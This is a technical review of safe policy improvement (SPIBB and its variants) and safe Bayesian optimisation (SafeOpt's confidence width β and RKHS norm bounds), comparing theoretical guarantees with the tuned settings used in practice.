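Laroche and colleagues write that N∧, unlike the count in the older theorem, is "not a property of the dataset, but a hyper-parameter of the algorithm". They advise a value "large enough to ensure safety and small enough to ensure improvement", which describes a good value but isn't a method for finding one. In practice they tried a range of values.

Later papers state the reason more directly. Wienhöft and colleagues write that the required count "often turns out to be too large for practical applications", so researchers treat it as a hyperparameter. Engelen and colleagues cite this practice as evidence that existing methods need too many samples.

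The loss the theorem allows falls as the threshold rises. On the grid with δ = 0.1, it is 253 for a threshold of 5, 179 for 10 and 126 for 20, but a user cannot choose between the three from these figures.

### A hundred thousand data sets from one grid

To see how often SPIBB fails, Laroche and colleagues repeated the same procedure 100,000 times. Each time, they used the baseline to generate a data set of between 10 and 10,000 runs, trained a policy with each algorithm at each setting, and evaluated each policy in the true grid. They report the mean return and the 1% CVaR, which is the mean return of the worst 1% of the trained policies.

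If that average is at or above the baseline's return, fewer than 1% of the data sets produced a policy worse than the baseline. The test therefore checks the guarantee a user wants, with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.01, but only for this grid and this baseline.

SPIBB passed everywhere except when a low threshold was combined with data sets of 10 runs. Ten runs of this baseline contain at least 190 moves on average, or about two for each of the 100 state-action pairs. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe and still came close to the best possible return on large data sets.

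The same learner without a threshold improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of policies were far below the baseline, sometimes even on very large data sets. More data did not steadily help because some state-action pairs stayed rare.

A second experiment broke one of the theorem's conditions by collecting the data with a policy that chose its moves at random, while SPIBB still copied the original baseline on rare pairs. SPIBB was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the data set had 20 runs or fewer. The learner without a threshold became safe from 100 runs, since random moves cover all the actions evenly. How low the threshold can safely be set therefore depends on which policy collected the data, and the formula for N∧ assumes it was the baseline.

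### Random environments and a helicopter

Results from one grid might not generalize, so Laroche and colleagues also generated a new environment and a new baseline for each of 100,000 repetitions. The environments have 50 states in the main text and 25 in an appendix. Each has four actions, four possible next states per action, and a reward of 1 for reaching the state that is hardest to reach. The baselines range from nearly random to nearly optimal.

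When the baseline was poor, almost any change improved it. The learner without a threshold did best, and SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets. When the baseline's performance was 90% of the way from random to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe by the 1% CVaR, and only with a high enough threshold. At low thresholds, they fell slightly below the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues add that a score of −0.5, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the optimum is 1, is still good, and that the theorem predicts such a loss. The optimal return in these environments is about 0.6, so with the strongest baselines a score of −0.5 is a loss of at most 0.03. For 50 states and a threshold of 10, the theorem allows a loss of about 234, so every possible result is compatible with it.

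The third test was a simulated helicopter that has to land near a target. Its state consists of two positions and two velocities, all continuous, so no state recurs exactly and ordinary counts are useless. Laroche and colleagues used an approximate count instead. Each recorded transition with the same action adds 1 if it started in the same state, less if it started nearby, and nothing if it started at a distance of 1 or more. They combined this count with deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

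Without a threshold, deep Q-learning produced a worse policy than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. A threshold of 1 beat the baseline on average, but beating it in the worst 10% of runs took a threshold of at least 8.

This is weaker evidence about safety than the grid results. The 300 runs for each setting came from only 20 data sets, with 15 networks trained on each. Since δ is a probability over data sets, 20 data sets are enough to detect a failure rate of 30% but not one of 1%. The theorem also does not apply, because it covers only environments with a finite number of states.

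### A safer variant with no proof

The last column of the table above shows relaxed SPIBB, a variant that Laroche and colleagues write as Π≤b-SPIBB. It may lower the probability of a rarely seen action but may not raise it. In the example, it drops action 1, which has the lowest estimated value, and moves that action's probability of 0.1 to action 3.

The change invalidates the proof, because the variant now acts on an estimate with no guarantee of accuracy. Suppose the true value of action 1 is 10, but the data happened to show a bad outcome. The baseline's true average value in this state is then 3.5, and SPIBB's is 3.9. Relaxed SPIBB's is 3.2, less than the baseline's, because it removed the best action based on one or two visits.

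In the experiments, however, relaxed SPIBB was safer than SPIBB and usually earned more. This is probably because a reasonable baseline rarely takes bad actions, so the actions with little data are mostly bad and removing them is usually right. The experiment with randomly collected data supports this explanation. There, an action's rarity was unrelated to its quality, and SPIBB did slightly better than the relaxed variant.

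A user who chooses relaxed SPIBB therefore relies on the baseline being sensible even in its rare choices. That assumption is plausible for an experienced clinician but doubtful for a controller with a fault that appears only in unusual states.

### Tuned rivals and a tuned δ

The theoretical settings of SPIBB's competitors were also unusable in these experiments, and Laroche and colleagues tuned those too. One competitor reduces the reward of each state-action pair by a penalty equal to a constant divided by the square root of the number of visits. In theory the constant is about 100 on the grid. Even after 10,000 visits to each pair, every move would carry a penalty of 1, equal to the reward for reaching the goal.

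The constant that worked was 0.003. At 0.002 or less, the penalty had almost no effect, and at 0.004 or more, the learned policy stayed away from the goal, where data were scarce. Even at 0.003, some policies trained on small data sets were much worse than the baseline.

A setting this narrow is hard to carry over to another problem. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, searched for the best settings on random environments and on Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. They chose settings for performance alone, not for any guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* gives settings for the helicopter.

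| Task | Count threshold | Penalty constant |
|---|---|---|
| Grid (Laroche and colleagues) | 5 to 20 | 0.003 |
| Random environments (Scholl and colleagues) | 10 | 0.05 |
| Wet Chicken (Scholl and colleagues) | 7 | 2 |
| Helicopter, 10,000 transitions (*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*) | 3 | 1 |
| Helicopter, 3,000 transitions (same paper) | 1 | 1.75 |

The penalty constant varies by a factor of more than 600 and the count threshold by a factor of 20. Part of the reason is that the penalty is an amount of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten requires multiplying the constant by ten, while the count threshold needs no such adjustment. This is a practical argument for SPIBB that does not depend on its theorem.

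The helicopter row also shows how much a comparison depends on the range of penalty constants searched. Laroche and colleagues tried constants from 0.001 to 0.1 on data sets of 10,000 transitions, and the penalty method stayed far below the baseline. The later paper used a constant of 1 on data sets of the same size and found that the method beat the baseline 88% of the time.

High-confidence policy improvement, the competing method that did best at δ = 0.9, is a more awkward case because the tuned number, δ, was a failure probability. The method trains a policy on part of the data and mixes it with the baseline in various proportions. On the remaining data, it estimates each mixture's return, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and picks the mixture with the highest result. The margin is the standard error of the estimate times a multiplier that depends on δ.

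With many runs, the multiplier is about 1.64 at δ = 0.05, zero at δ = 0.5 and about −1.28 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.9 the method therefore adds a margin where it should subtract one, so it favours the mixtures whose returns are most uncertain. Laroche and colleagues found that δ = 1 gave the best average return but was very unsafe on small data sets, so they kept 0.9 as a compromise.

A δ chosen in this way only controls how readily the method moves away from the baseline, and no longer represents how much risk the user accepts. What remains of the formal guarantee depends on the method's assumption that average returns are normally distributed. Reports of a tuned δ should therefore include the failure rate measured in tests, the environment, and the number of data sets used.

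### Soft bootstrapping and its missing guarantee

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB treats a state-action pair with 19 visits as unknown and one with 20 as known. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced this cut-off with an error budget ε. Each action has an error that shrinks with the square root of its number of visits. The size of the change in each action's probability is multiplied by that action's error, and the sum of these products in each state may not exceed ε.

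Suppose well-sampled actions have an error of 0.2 and rare ones an error of 1. Moving 0.1 of probability between two well-sampled actions uses 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.04 of the error budget. Moving the same amount from a well-sampled action to a rare one uses 0.1 × (0.2 + 1) = 0.12. A budget of 0.2 allows either move, whereas SPIBB would forbid the second. A fast version of the algorithm repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error, until it has used the whole budget.

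In their experiments, this soft version was safer than SPIBB and achieved higher returns. They also presented it as provably safe, as long as uncertainty does not grow too fast along a run. On average, the error of the next state-action pair must be less than 1/γ times the error of the current one. With γ = 0.95, the error can grow by at most about 5% per step.

Scholl and colleagues showed that this condition fails in very simple environments. One example is a state with a single action that leads to one of two final states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the first state, they contain about 50 to each final state, so the error at each final state is about √2 times as large. The condition then fails whenever γ is above 0.71.

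They then tested the condition on the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and data set that satisfied it for all state-action pairs. By then, according to Scholl and colleagues, two other papers had repeated the claim that the algorithm was provably safe.

Nadjahi and colleagues gave a second theorem without this condition. It requires the new policy's actions in every state to be at least as good on average as the baseline's, but the original algorithms do not enforce this. The proof also applies Hoeffding's inequality to values computed from the estimated model, although these are not averages of independent draws.

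Scholl and colleagues fixed both problems by estimating the baseline's values as the average of the returns that followed each state-action pair in the data, and by adding the missing requirement to the algorithm. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is then at most ε/(1−γ) times the largest possible return. The averaged returns must be independent, so several visits to the same pair within one run cannot all count.

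On the grid with ζ = δ = 0.1, this theorem allows a budget of 0.005. Moving all the probability from one action to another then requires about 2.4 million visits to each, roughly a thirteenth of SPIBB's 32 million. The count is lower because the proof only needs estimates of the baseline's values, and the baseline was fixed before data collection, which removes the factor of 2^|S|. But with 20 visits to each action, the same budget allows a shift of only 0.3 percentage points. Scholl and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the bounds become useful only with "huge amounts of data".

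Their tuned settings are far from that budget. On the random environments, they chose ε = 2 and δ = 1 for the provable algorithm. With these values, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 40 with probability at least zero, though returns cannot exceed 1. The settings allow a complete switch between two actions once each has about 12 visits. This is almost the same rule as SPIBB with its tuned threshold of 10, so two quite different formulas were about equally cautious after tuning.

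The best-performing algorithm of the family in their tests was again one without a proof. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, not decreases, which is the idea behind relaxed SPIBB.

### When the baseline is also an estimate

SPIBB requires the probability of each of the baseline's actions, which records of human decisions do not contain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* estimates these probabilities from the same data. This adds a term to the guaranteed loss. The term shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows, but changing N∧ cannot reduce it.

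The helicopter experiment used 1,000 data sets of each size, a much better test than the original 20. The table shows how often the trained policy beat the baseline's average score of 2.27 and the score that 99% of the policies exceeded. The estimated baseline here is a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions.

| Method | Beat baseline, 3,000 transitions | 99% scored above | Beat baseline, 10,000 transitions | 99% scored above |
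|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% | 1.90 | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| Soft SPIBB, known baseline | 99.0% | 2.31 | 100% | 2.82 |
| Soft SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 1.71 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| Reward penalty | 0.6% | −0.99 | 87.6% | 0.23 |
| Deep Q-learning, no protection | 0.1% | −1.00 | 7.6% | −1.00 |

SPIBB's threshold was 3 for the larger data sets and 1 for the smaller ones. Lowering the threshold makes sense for performance, because with little data a high one would leave the baseline almost unchanged. But it also removes protection where the estimates are worst. With 3,000 transitions, about 7% of the policies performed worse than the baseline, even when SPIBB was given the exact baseline.

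The paper reports that performance was stable over a wide range of settings. Its threshold of 3 is not directly comparable with the 8 that Laroche and colleagues needed, because the two papers measure bad runs differently. The later paper's approximate count also depends on a distance setting, which determines how near a recorded state must be to count. A larger distance raises every count, so a threshold on continuous problems can't be interpreted without the counting rule.

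### Comparing methods at equal ζ

A tighter theorem should let users lower N∧ without losing safety. Wienhöft and colleagues wanted to test this for their two bounds, but the counts those bounds require are also in the millions. So they started from a tuned threshold for SPIBB and computed the loss ζ that SPIBB's theorem gives for it. They then found the threshold at which each of their own bounds gives the same ζ, and ran SPIBB with all three thresholds, 1,000 times for each data set size.

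On the grid, the inverse-beta threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as the original. But all three versions run the same algorithm and differ only in N∧. For the two-successor bound, ζ cancels out of the calculation, apart from the small term for the gain in the estimated model, leaving a ratio of two logarithms. This ratio is 0.55 on the grid with δ = 0.1, so a tuned threshold of 20 becomes 11, whether the shared ζ is 0.1 or 126.

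The experiment therefore shows the effect of lowering N∧ to about half its value, which anyone tuning the threshold could have tried without a new theorem. It does not show that the lower threshold is as safe as the original, because the ζ they share is vacuous.

The ratio also varies for reasons unrelated to risk. With four actions and 376 states, the size of their largest benchmark, it is about 0.07, so a threshold of 200 would become 14. If the two-successor count includes the errors that its published proof leaves out, the ratio on the grid is about 1.9, and the threshold of 20 would rise to 39.

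On the grid, SPIBB's formula gives an error above 1 for any threshold below 50, but the inverse-beta bound's error for a state-action pair can never exceed 1. Matching the two errors at these thresholds therefore gives an inverse-beta threshold of zero, which provides no protection.

### Why a low threshold can be enough

The theorem has to cover the worst case, in which all the errors push the policy in the same harmful direction. But the failures that Laroche and colleagues saw came simply from state-action pairs with only one or two visits.

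A few more visits to each state-action pair prevent most of these errors. Suppose the robot slips to the right 10% of the time when it tries to go up. After a single visit, there is a 10% chance that the model shows "up" as always moving right. After 5 visits, the chance that the robot slipped right on most of them is below 1%, and after 10 visits it is about 1 in 7,000. An estimate from 20 visits still has a standard error of about 10 percentage points on the 75% chance of moving as intended. But it is good enough to choose between routes, because neighbouring cells have similar values, so a small error rarely changes which action is best.

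For the remaining pairs, where data are scarce, SPIBB follows the baseline policy of the existing system, so a gap in the data leads to a missed improvement rather than a new mistake. This also makes SPIBB with a threshold of 10 safer than a learner that ignores pairs with fewer than 10 visits and has no sensible policy to fall back on.

### Where it stops being enough

These reasons depend on the environment, and the benchmarks share features that favour low thresholds. In the grid and the random environments, the worst outcome of a move is a delay. But if an action destroys the robot 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that the robot survives all of the first 20 visits. The action then appears harmless in the estimated model, and SPIBB may choose it every time. It takes about 300 visits to get that chance below 5%, so thresholds of 5 to 20 offer almost no protection against such rare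 events.

Larger thresholds are also needed when one estimate is used for many state-action pairs, as Engelen and colleagues found with pooled data. The same is true in the random environments when the baseline is already strong, because there is little room to improve on it and many ways to do worse.

Laroche and colleagues tuned the threshold by testing every policy in the true environment, so they could see which values failed. Someone with a single set of hospital records cannot generate 100,000 more sets to find out whether 7 is too low. Anyone who copies the 7 from the paper assumes that the hospital resembles the paper's simulator in the size of its data set, the quality of its baseline and the rarity of its worst outcomes.

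## Setting the confidence width when the agent explores

A machine that learns by acting cannot practise first, because every trial happens on the machine itself. Engineers face this problem when they tune a controller on real hardware. They choose a setting, run the machine, record a score, and use the scores so far to choose the next setting. Bayesian optimisation automates that choice with a statistical model of the score. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) reviews 110 papers that used it to tune controllers on hardware.

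Safe Bayesian optimisation adds a hard safety constraint, which here means that no trial may use a setting whose true score is below a minimum h. The confidence multiplier β determines which settings count as safe to try.

### From measurements to a safe set

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the score at every input as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Its kernel sets how similar the scores at two inputs should be. Suppose a controller has one gain to tune, and the kernel gives a similarity of 1 to identical gains and 0.61 to gains one unit apart. Before any trial, the model predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every gain. The engineers know that a gain of 5 is safe, so they run it and measure a score of 1.5, with a measurement error of about 0.1. At gain 5, the mean rises to 1.49 and the standard deviation falls to 0.10. At gain 6, where the evidence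 is indirect, the mean rises to 0.90 and the standard deviation falls only to 0.80.

SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) turns these predictions into intervals μ ± βσ and uses a Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope the score can have, to extend safety from one input to its neighbours. A new input joins the safe set if the lower end of the interval at a safe input, minus L times the distance between the two inputs, is at least h. With h = 0, L = 1 and β = 2, the lower end at gain 5 is 1.29, so the safe set grows from gain 5 alone to all gains between 3.7 and 6.3.

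SafeOpt chooses its next input from two groups of safe inputs. Some might have the best score, because the upper end of their interval is above every lower end found so far. Others might enlarge the safe set, because a score at the upper end of their interval would certify an input outside the set as safe. SafeOpt tries the input from either group with the widest interval, updates the model and repeats.

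No trial is unsafe if the true score lies inside every interval, but if an interval's lower end is above the true score, SafeOpt may certify a gain that breaks the machine.

### The theoretical width

The theorem needs a β large enough for the intervals to contain the true score at all inputs and after every trial, with probability at least 1−δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a form that they derive from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

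β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

B is an upper bound on the score function's RKHS norm. R bounds the size of the measurement noise (its standard deviation, if the noise is normal), λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and K is the matrix of kernel similarities between the inputs tried so far. The determinant grows with every measurement, fastest when the inputs are far apart, so the noise term rises as data accumulate.

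The two terms bound two sources of error in the mean. The mean at an input is a weighted sum of the measured scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum would differ from the true score by at most the norm times σ even if every measurement were exact. Noise in the measurements adds an error of at most σ times a quantity that depends only on the noise. Both bounds are proportional to σ, so one multiplier covers them.

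The exponent of the determinant is worth checking before programming the formula from the paper. Fiedler and colleagues also write the root as √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)), which agrees with the identity displayed below it only if the determinant is replaced by its square root. Leaving out that inner square root makes β larger and so more cautious. In the example with the gain, with B = 10 and δ = 0.01, β becomes 14.3 instead of 13.7 after one trial, and 23.9 instead of 20.1 after 20 widely spaced trials.

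At 13.7, the lower end of the interval at gain 5 is 0.12, and the safe set runs only from 4.88 to 5.12. If the measured score had been 1.3 instead of 1.5, the lower end would have been negative, and SafeOpt could not have certified any gain other than the one it started with.

The older formula used in most proofs replaces the determinant with the maximum information gain, which is the most that any t measurements could reveal about the function. This makes it harder to use, because the gain is difficult to compute and usually has to be overestimated.

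Most of the 32 million visits in the count threshold came from slack in the proof, but the norm term has no such slack. A single kernel-shaped bump of height 10 has a norm of 10. Before any data, the model predicts 0 ± 1 at the bump's peak, so the confidence interval misses the true value unless β is at least 10. The theoretical β for such functions is therefore above 10 at any noise level, about five times the constant most users choose.

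### Two, three or four

Fiedler and colleagues found published implementations that kept β at 2, 3 or 4 throughout a run. In a later summary for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, every earlier implementation had replaced the theoretical value of β, usually with 2.

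A confidence width of two standard deviations is appealing because it covers about 95% of outcomes in a normal distribution. That figure applies to a single input, and only if the function really is a random draw from the model. SafeOpt needs coverage at every input at once. If 20 unrelated inputs each have 95% coverage, the chance of covering all of them is only 36%.

To measure how often β = 2 fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set. They then checked on a fine grid whether the whole function lay inside μ ± 2σ. On average, the function left this band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

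That standard deviation is close to the largest possible for such an average (about 4,450), which would occur only if each function failed always or never. So the failures depended mostly on the function and very little on the noise, partly because all the measurements lay between 0 and 1. Over most of the interval the model therefore still predicted roughly 0 ± 1, and any function that went above 2 there was bound to escape.

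A confidence bound that misses the function makes SafeOpt unsafe only if the algorithm acts on it, so they also ran SafeOpt. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average, gave SafeOpt a valid Lipschitz constant, and started each run from a random safe input. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 tried an unsafe input. None did with the theoretical β, computed using the true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01. When they used the same formula but understated the norm as 2.5, 1,338 runs tried an unsafe input.

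Both counts match the worst function in the summary of all 100, so they are not typical. The summary also gives the averages. Final performance is how far the algorithm got from the safety threshold toward the best possible score, as a share of the total distance.

| Setting (true norm 10) | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
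| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm set to 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The theoretical β is usable here, unlike the theoretical count threshold. It lowers performance by about six points on average and leaves nearly a third of the runs stuck at the start, presumably because the intervals were too wide to certify anything new. No runs were unsafe, although the guarantee allows 1%, which suggests that the bound is still conservative for functions of this kind. Overstating the norm by a factor of two leaves more than two thirds of the runs stuck.

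Subtracting the noise term from a constant β gives the norm that the constant implies. With the noise settings that Fiedler and colleagues list for their main comparison (R = λ = 0.01), the noise term is about 0.4 after one trial and at most 1 after 20. A β of 2 therefore implies a norm of at most 1.6 at the start and perhaps as little as 1 by the end, and a β of 4 implies a norm between 3 and 3.6. Adding the noise term to the understated norm of 2.5 gives a β of about 2.9 to 3.5, so the 13% of runs that were unsafe with that norm on the worst function is a fair indication of how the popular constant 3 would perform.

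A correct formula for β can also fail if the kernel is wrong. The kernel's length scale sets how far the similarity between inputs reaches, and when it was four times too long, the theoretical β no longer kept SafeOpt safe. Fiedler and colleagues report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. An average can't exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far above the permitted 1%. The length scale matters because the norm is measured relative to the kernel. A function with a norm of 10 under one kernel may have a much larger norm under another, or no finite norm.

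### Tuning β on the machine

The count threshold in SPIBB could be tuned in simulation. Fiedler and colleagues argue that a hard safety constraint rules out tuning β by starting with a large value, lowering it until something goes wrong, and then raising it again, because the constraint applies from the first trial. A user could learn that β is too low only by causing the event that β is meant to prevent.

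Stopping just before the first accident does not help much. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence takes about 300 safe runs in a row. Most hardware studies do far fewer, and each run puts the machine at risk. Experience with other machines is a poor substitute, since β = 2 was unsafe in 4% of runs on average but in 29% on the worst function, and someone with a new machine does not know which function it resembles.

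Fiedler and colleagues argue that if the user finds a β by trial and error and then runs SafeOpt with it, the result is a different algorithm from the one in the theorem. They therefore decline to compare the performance of the two. The objection is sound for a surgical device or an expensive plant, but weaker for a small robot that falls over on a mat, where a crash means losing a minute and some information.

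Fiedler and colleagues write that a constant β can be a useful heuristic, as its record in robotics shows, and that where a few crashes are acceptable, an algorithm that allows for them may find better settings because it can explore more boldly. Their table supports using β = 2 in such cases, since 96% of runs were safe and almost all of them got started. But it has no row for an ordinary optimiser without safe sets, so it does not show how many accidents β = 2 prevented. A constant is defensible where failures are acceptable, provided that the user calls the method cautious, reports the failures and does not claim safety "with probability at least 1−δ".

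A compromise is to adjust the model's standard deviation σ using held-out data. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) gives the theoretical β, then enlarges σ until intervals of 1.96σ cover at least 95% of a validation set. Because this adjustment can only enlarge σ, a β that was valid before stays valid. But the check cannot show that B was large enough, because the validation points come from where the machine has already been. The intervals could cover 95% of those points and still miss the true value just outside the safe set.

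### What nobody knows about the norm

The theoretical β is reliable only if B is a valid upper bound on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and concluded that none provides a way to derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

If a function is a sum of bumps that are far apart, its norm is the square root of the sum of their squared heights. One bump of height 10 has a norm of 10, and so do 25 bumps of height 2. An engineer who knows only that a score never exceeds 2 therefore can't tell whether its norm is 2 or 10, because the norm also depends on how many times the score rises and falls across all settings, including those considered too risky to test.

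Those settings may account for most of the total. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at each step. With a = 0.9999 the state decays toward zero, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, the first has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about the same factor. A score based on the final state is therefore nearly flat below a = 1 and very steep above it, and the steep region, which the algorithm should never enter, makes the score's norm very large.

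Measurements alone also can't provide the upper bound on the norm that safety requires. The smoothest function through the data has the smallest norm of all the functions that fit, so its norm is a lower bound on the true one. Functions with arbitrarily large norms can fit any finite set of measurements, because the data don't constrain how much they vary between the points.

### Estimating the norm from data

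Getting an upper bound from data therefore takes an extra assumption. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) assumes that it can generate random functions whose norms are, on average, at least as large as the true function's norm. At each step, a small neural network proposes a value for B from the norm of the current mean and the density of the measurements. The algorithm then generates thousands of random functions that pass near the measured scores, computes their norms, and accepts B only if it exceeds the average norm plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. If B is still too small after the maximum number of random functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a user-chosen safety factor.

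In a toy example with a true norm of 1, the required B was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. Unlike a fixed guess, the estimate starts out conservative and tightens as data accumulate.

But Hoeffding's inequality only ensures that the computed average is close to the true average of the random norms. The norm of the machine's own score function could still be larger than that average. Tokmak and colleagues say that their assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the random functions are too tame. In one test, they deliberately made the random functions too tame, with a true norm of 2. SafeOpt with a fixed B of 0.4 tried unsafe inputs, while their algorithm stayed safe because the neural network's guess was good, which isn't guaranteed.

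The 2025 algorithm makes a different assumption, that the norm of the true function is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. It generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm, and can discard nearly 80 of the largest before taking the next largest norm as B. With the settings used in the experiments, B is large enough with probability at least 0.9, and this statement holds with confidence 0.99. Because δ = 0.01 covers only the noise, the probability that a whole run is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, rather than the 99% a user might expect from seeing δ in the list of settings.

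In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low twice, well within the permitted 10%. However, the test functions came from much the same kind of generator as the random functions the algorithm compares them with. On six simulated robots and vehicles, each with a controller trained in one simulator and then moved to an altered one, the algorithm improved the score without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with a small norm often violated the limit, for example by crashing the lunar lander, and with a large norm it mostly explored very little or stopped early. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum controller over 30 trials without a failure.

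Part of the improvement comes from estimating separate norms for small cubes around each measurement, which leaves out the cliffs elsewhere. However, the paper's guarantee applies to each cube separately. With three cubes around each of 30 measurements, allowing each estimate a 10% chance of being wrong gives no guarantee that all 90 are right.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that a real machine's score function is fixed, so treating it as a random draw puts a prior on it. They describe the result as essentially Bayesian. Instead of guessing the norm, the user chooses how the random functions are made, including the number of bumps and their largest height. β still depends on these tuned choices, though measurements can now correct them. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) checks its norm estimate by testing the resulting error bound on a fine grid,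 for a curve fitted through 50 data points.

### Newer bounds and the term they leave alone

Another line of work improves the formula for β. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) drops the usual assumption that extreme measurement errors are as rare as under a normal distribution. Its algorithm draws many noise samples from a model of the sensor and takes the largest as a bound. β is then the norm plus a term computed from these bounds. This suits radar or network delays, where large errors are common, but it requires the user to know the norm and be able to simulate the noise.

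Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, derive a tight uncertainty bound for cases where the noise never exceeds a fixed size. The bound has the same structure as the usual Gaussian process interval, so existing software can use it easily. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) extends the guarantee to a faster approximation of the Gaussian process. Like the full model, the approximation still needs an upper bound on the norm.

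When the norm makes up most of β, refining the noise term can change β only slightly. With a norm of 10 and the noise settings above, removing the noise term completely would lower β by less than 10%. Refinements matter more when the noise is large, as in the gain example, where noise contributed 3.7 of the 13.7 after a single trial.

### Letting β follow the violations

Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid the norm by adjusting β during the run. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) describes their method, which uses online conformal prediction to widen or narrow intervals according to how often they have recently been wrong. The user chooses the fraction α of trials that may be unsafe. The algorithm keeps a running excess, which rises after each unsafe trial and usually falls a little after each safe one, and converts it into β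 through the normal distribution. An excess of 0.95 gives a β of 1.96, and an excess of 0.5 gives 0.67. An excess of 1 or more gives an infinite β, which leaves only the inputs known to be safe from the start.

Suppose a run has 100 trials, α is 0.1, the excess starts at 0.95 and the update rate is 0.5. Each safe trial lowers the excess by 0.045, so after ten safe trials β has fallen from 1.96 to 0.67. One unsafe trial then adds 0.455 to the excess and raises β to 2.0. Since an excess of 1 stops all risky trials, at most 10 trials can be unsafe, for any function. This bound requires only a safe input to fall back on and a reliable record of which trials were unsafe, so it holds even if the kernel, norm or Lipschitz constant is wrong.

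But SafeOpt's theorem guarantees with high probability that no trial is unsafe, whereas the conformal rule permits 10 unsafe trials in 100. Runs tend to use up that allowance, because β keeps falling until an unsafe trial occurs. The rule is also of little use for short runs. With 20 trials and an α of 0.01, no unsafe trials are allowed, so the excess rises even after safe trials. With the same starting values, β becomes infinite after three safe trials and exploration ends.

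The long-run rate makes sense when many small harms are tolerable and no single one is a disaster. Avery and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial in which a new treatment must not do worse than standard care by more than a set margin. Nobody observes how a patient on the new treatment would have done under standard care, so Avery and colleagues predict an upper limit for that outcome. This limit has a small probability of being wrong, and they lower α to compensate. Their main experiments used a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, not patients. A hospital could reasonably accept that 1% of a thousand patients have slightly worse blood pressure than they otherwise would, but not that 1% die.

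### Exploring with whole policies

SafeOpt tunes only a few parameters, but model-based reinforcement learning uses the same intervals for a learned model of the system's dynamics, so it also requires a choice of β. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every component of the true dynamics has an RKHS norm of at most B. With a suitable β, there is then a probability of at least 1−δ that the set of plausible models contains the true one after every episode. The algorithm calculates each policy's expected cost in the worst of these models and explores only with policies that it can certify as safe. It first chooses safe policies that visit uncertain states, which shrinks the set of models and enlarges the set of safe policies, and only later maximises reward.

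The theorem covers safety during learning, in terms of expected cost, and the quality of the final policy. In theory, however, the safe set grows slowly. A new policy joins the set if its distance from a certified policy is within the certified policy's remaining cost allowance, and this distance grows with the square of the episode length. For example, if an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the Lipschitz constants are 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then with 10 units of cost to spare, the new policy's actions may differ from the certified policy's by at most about 0.0001.

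For the large experiments, As and colleagues instead use a practical variant that combines the idea with Dreamer, a neural-network model that can learn from camera images. The assumption about the norm does not transfer directly to such a network, and they point to separate calibration methods for these models. They report "significantly fewer constraint violations" on the image-based benchmarks. This is useful evidence that pessimism about the model reduces accidents, but it falls short of the zero violations (up to δ) that the theorem offers.

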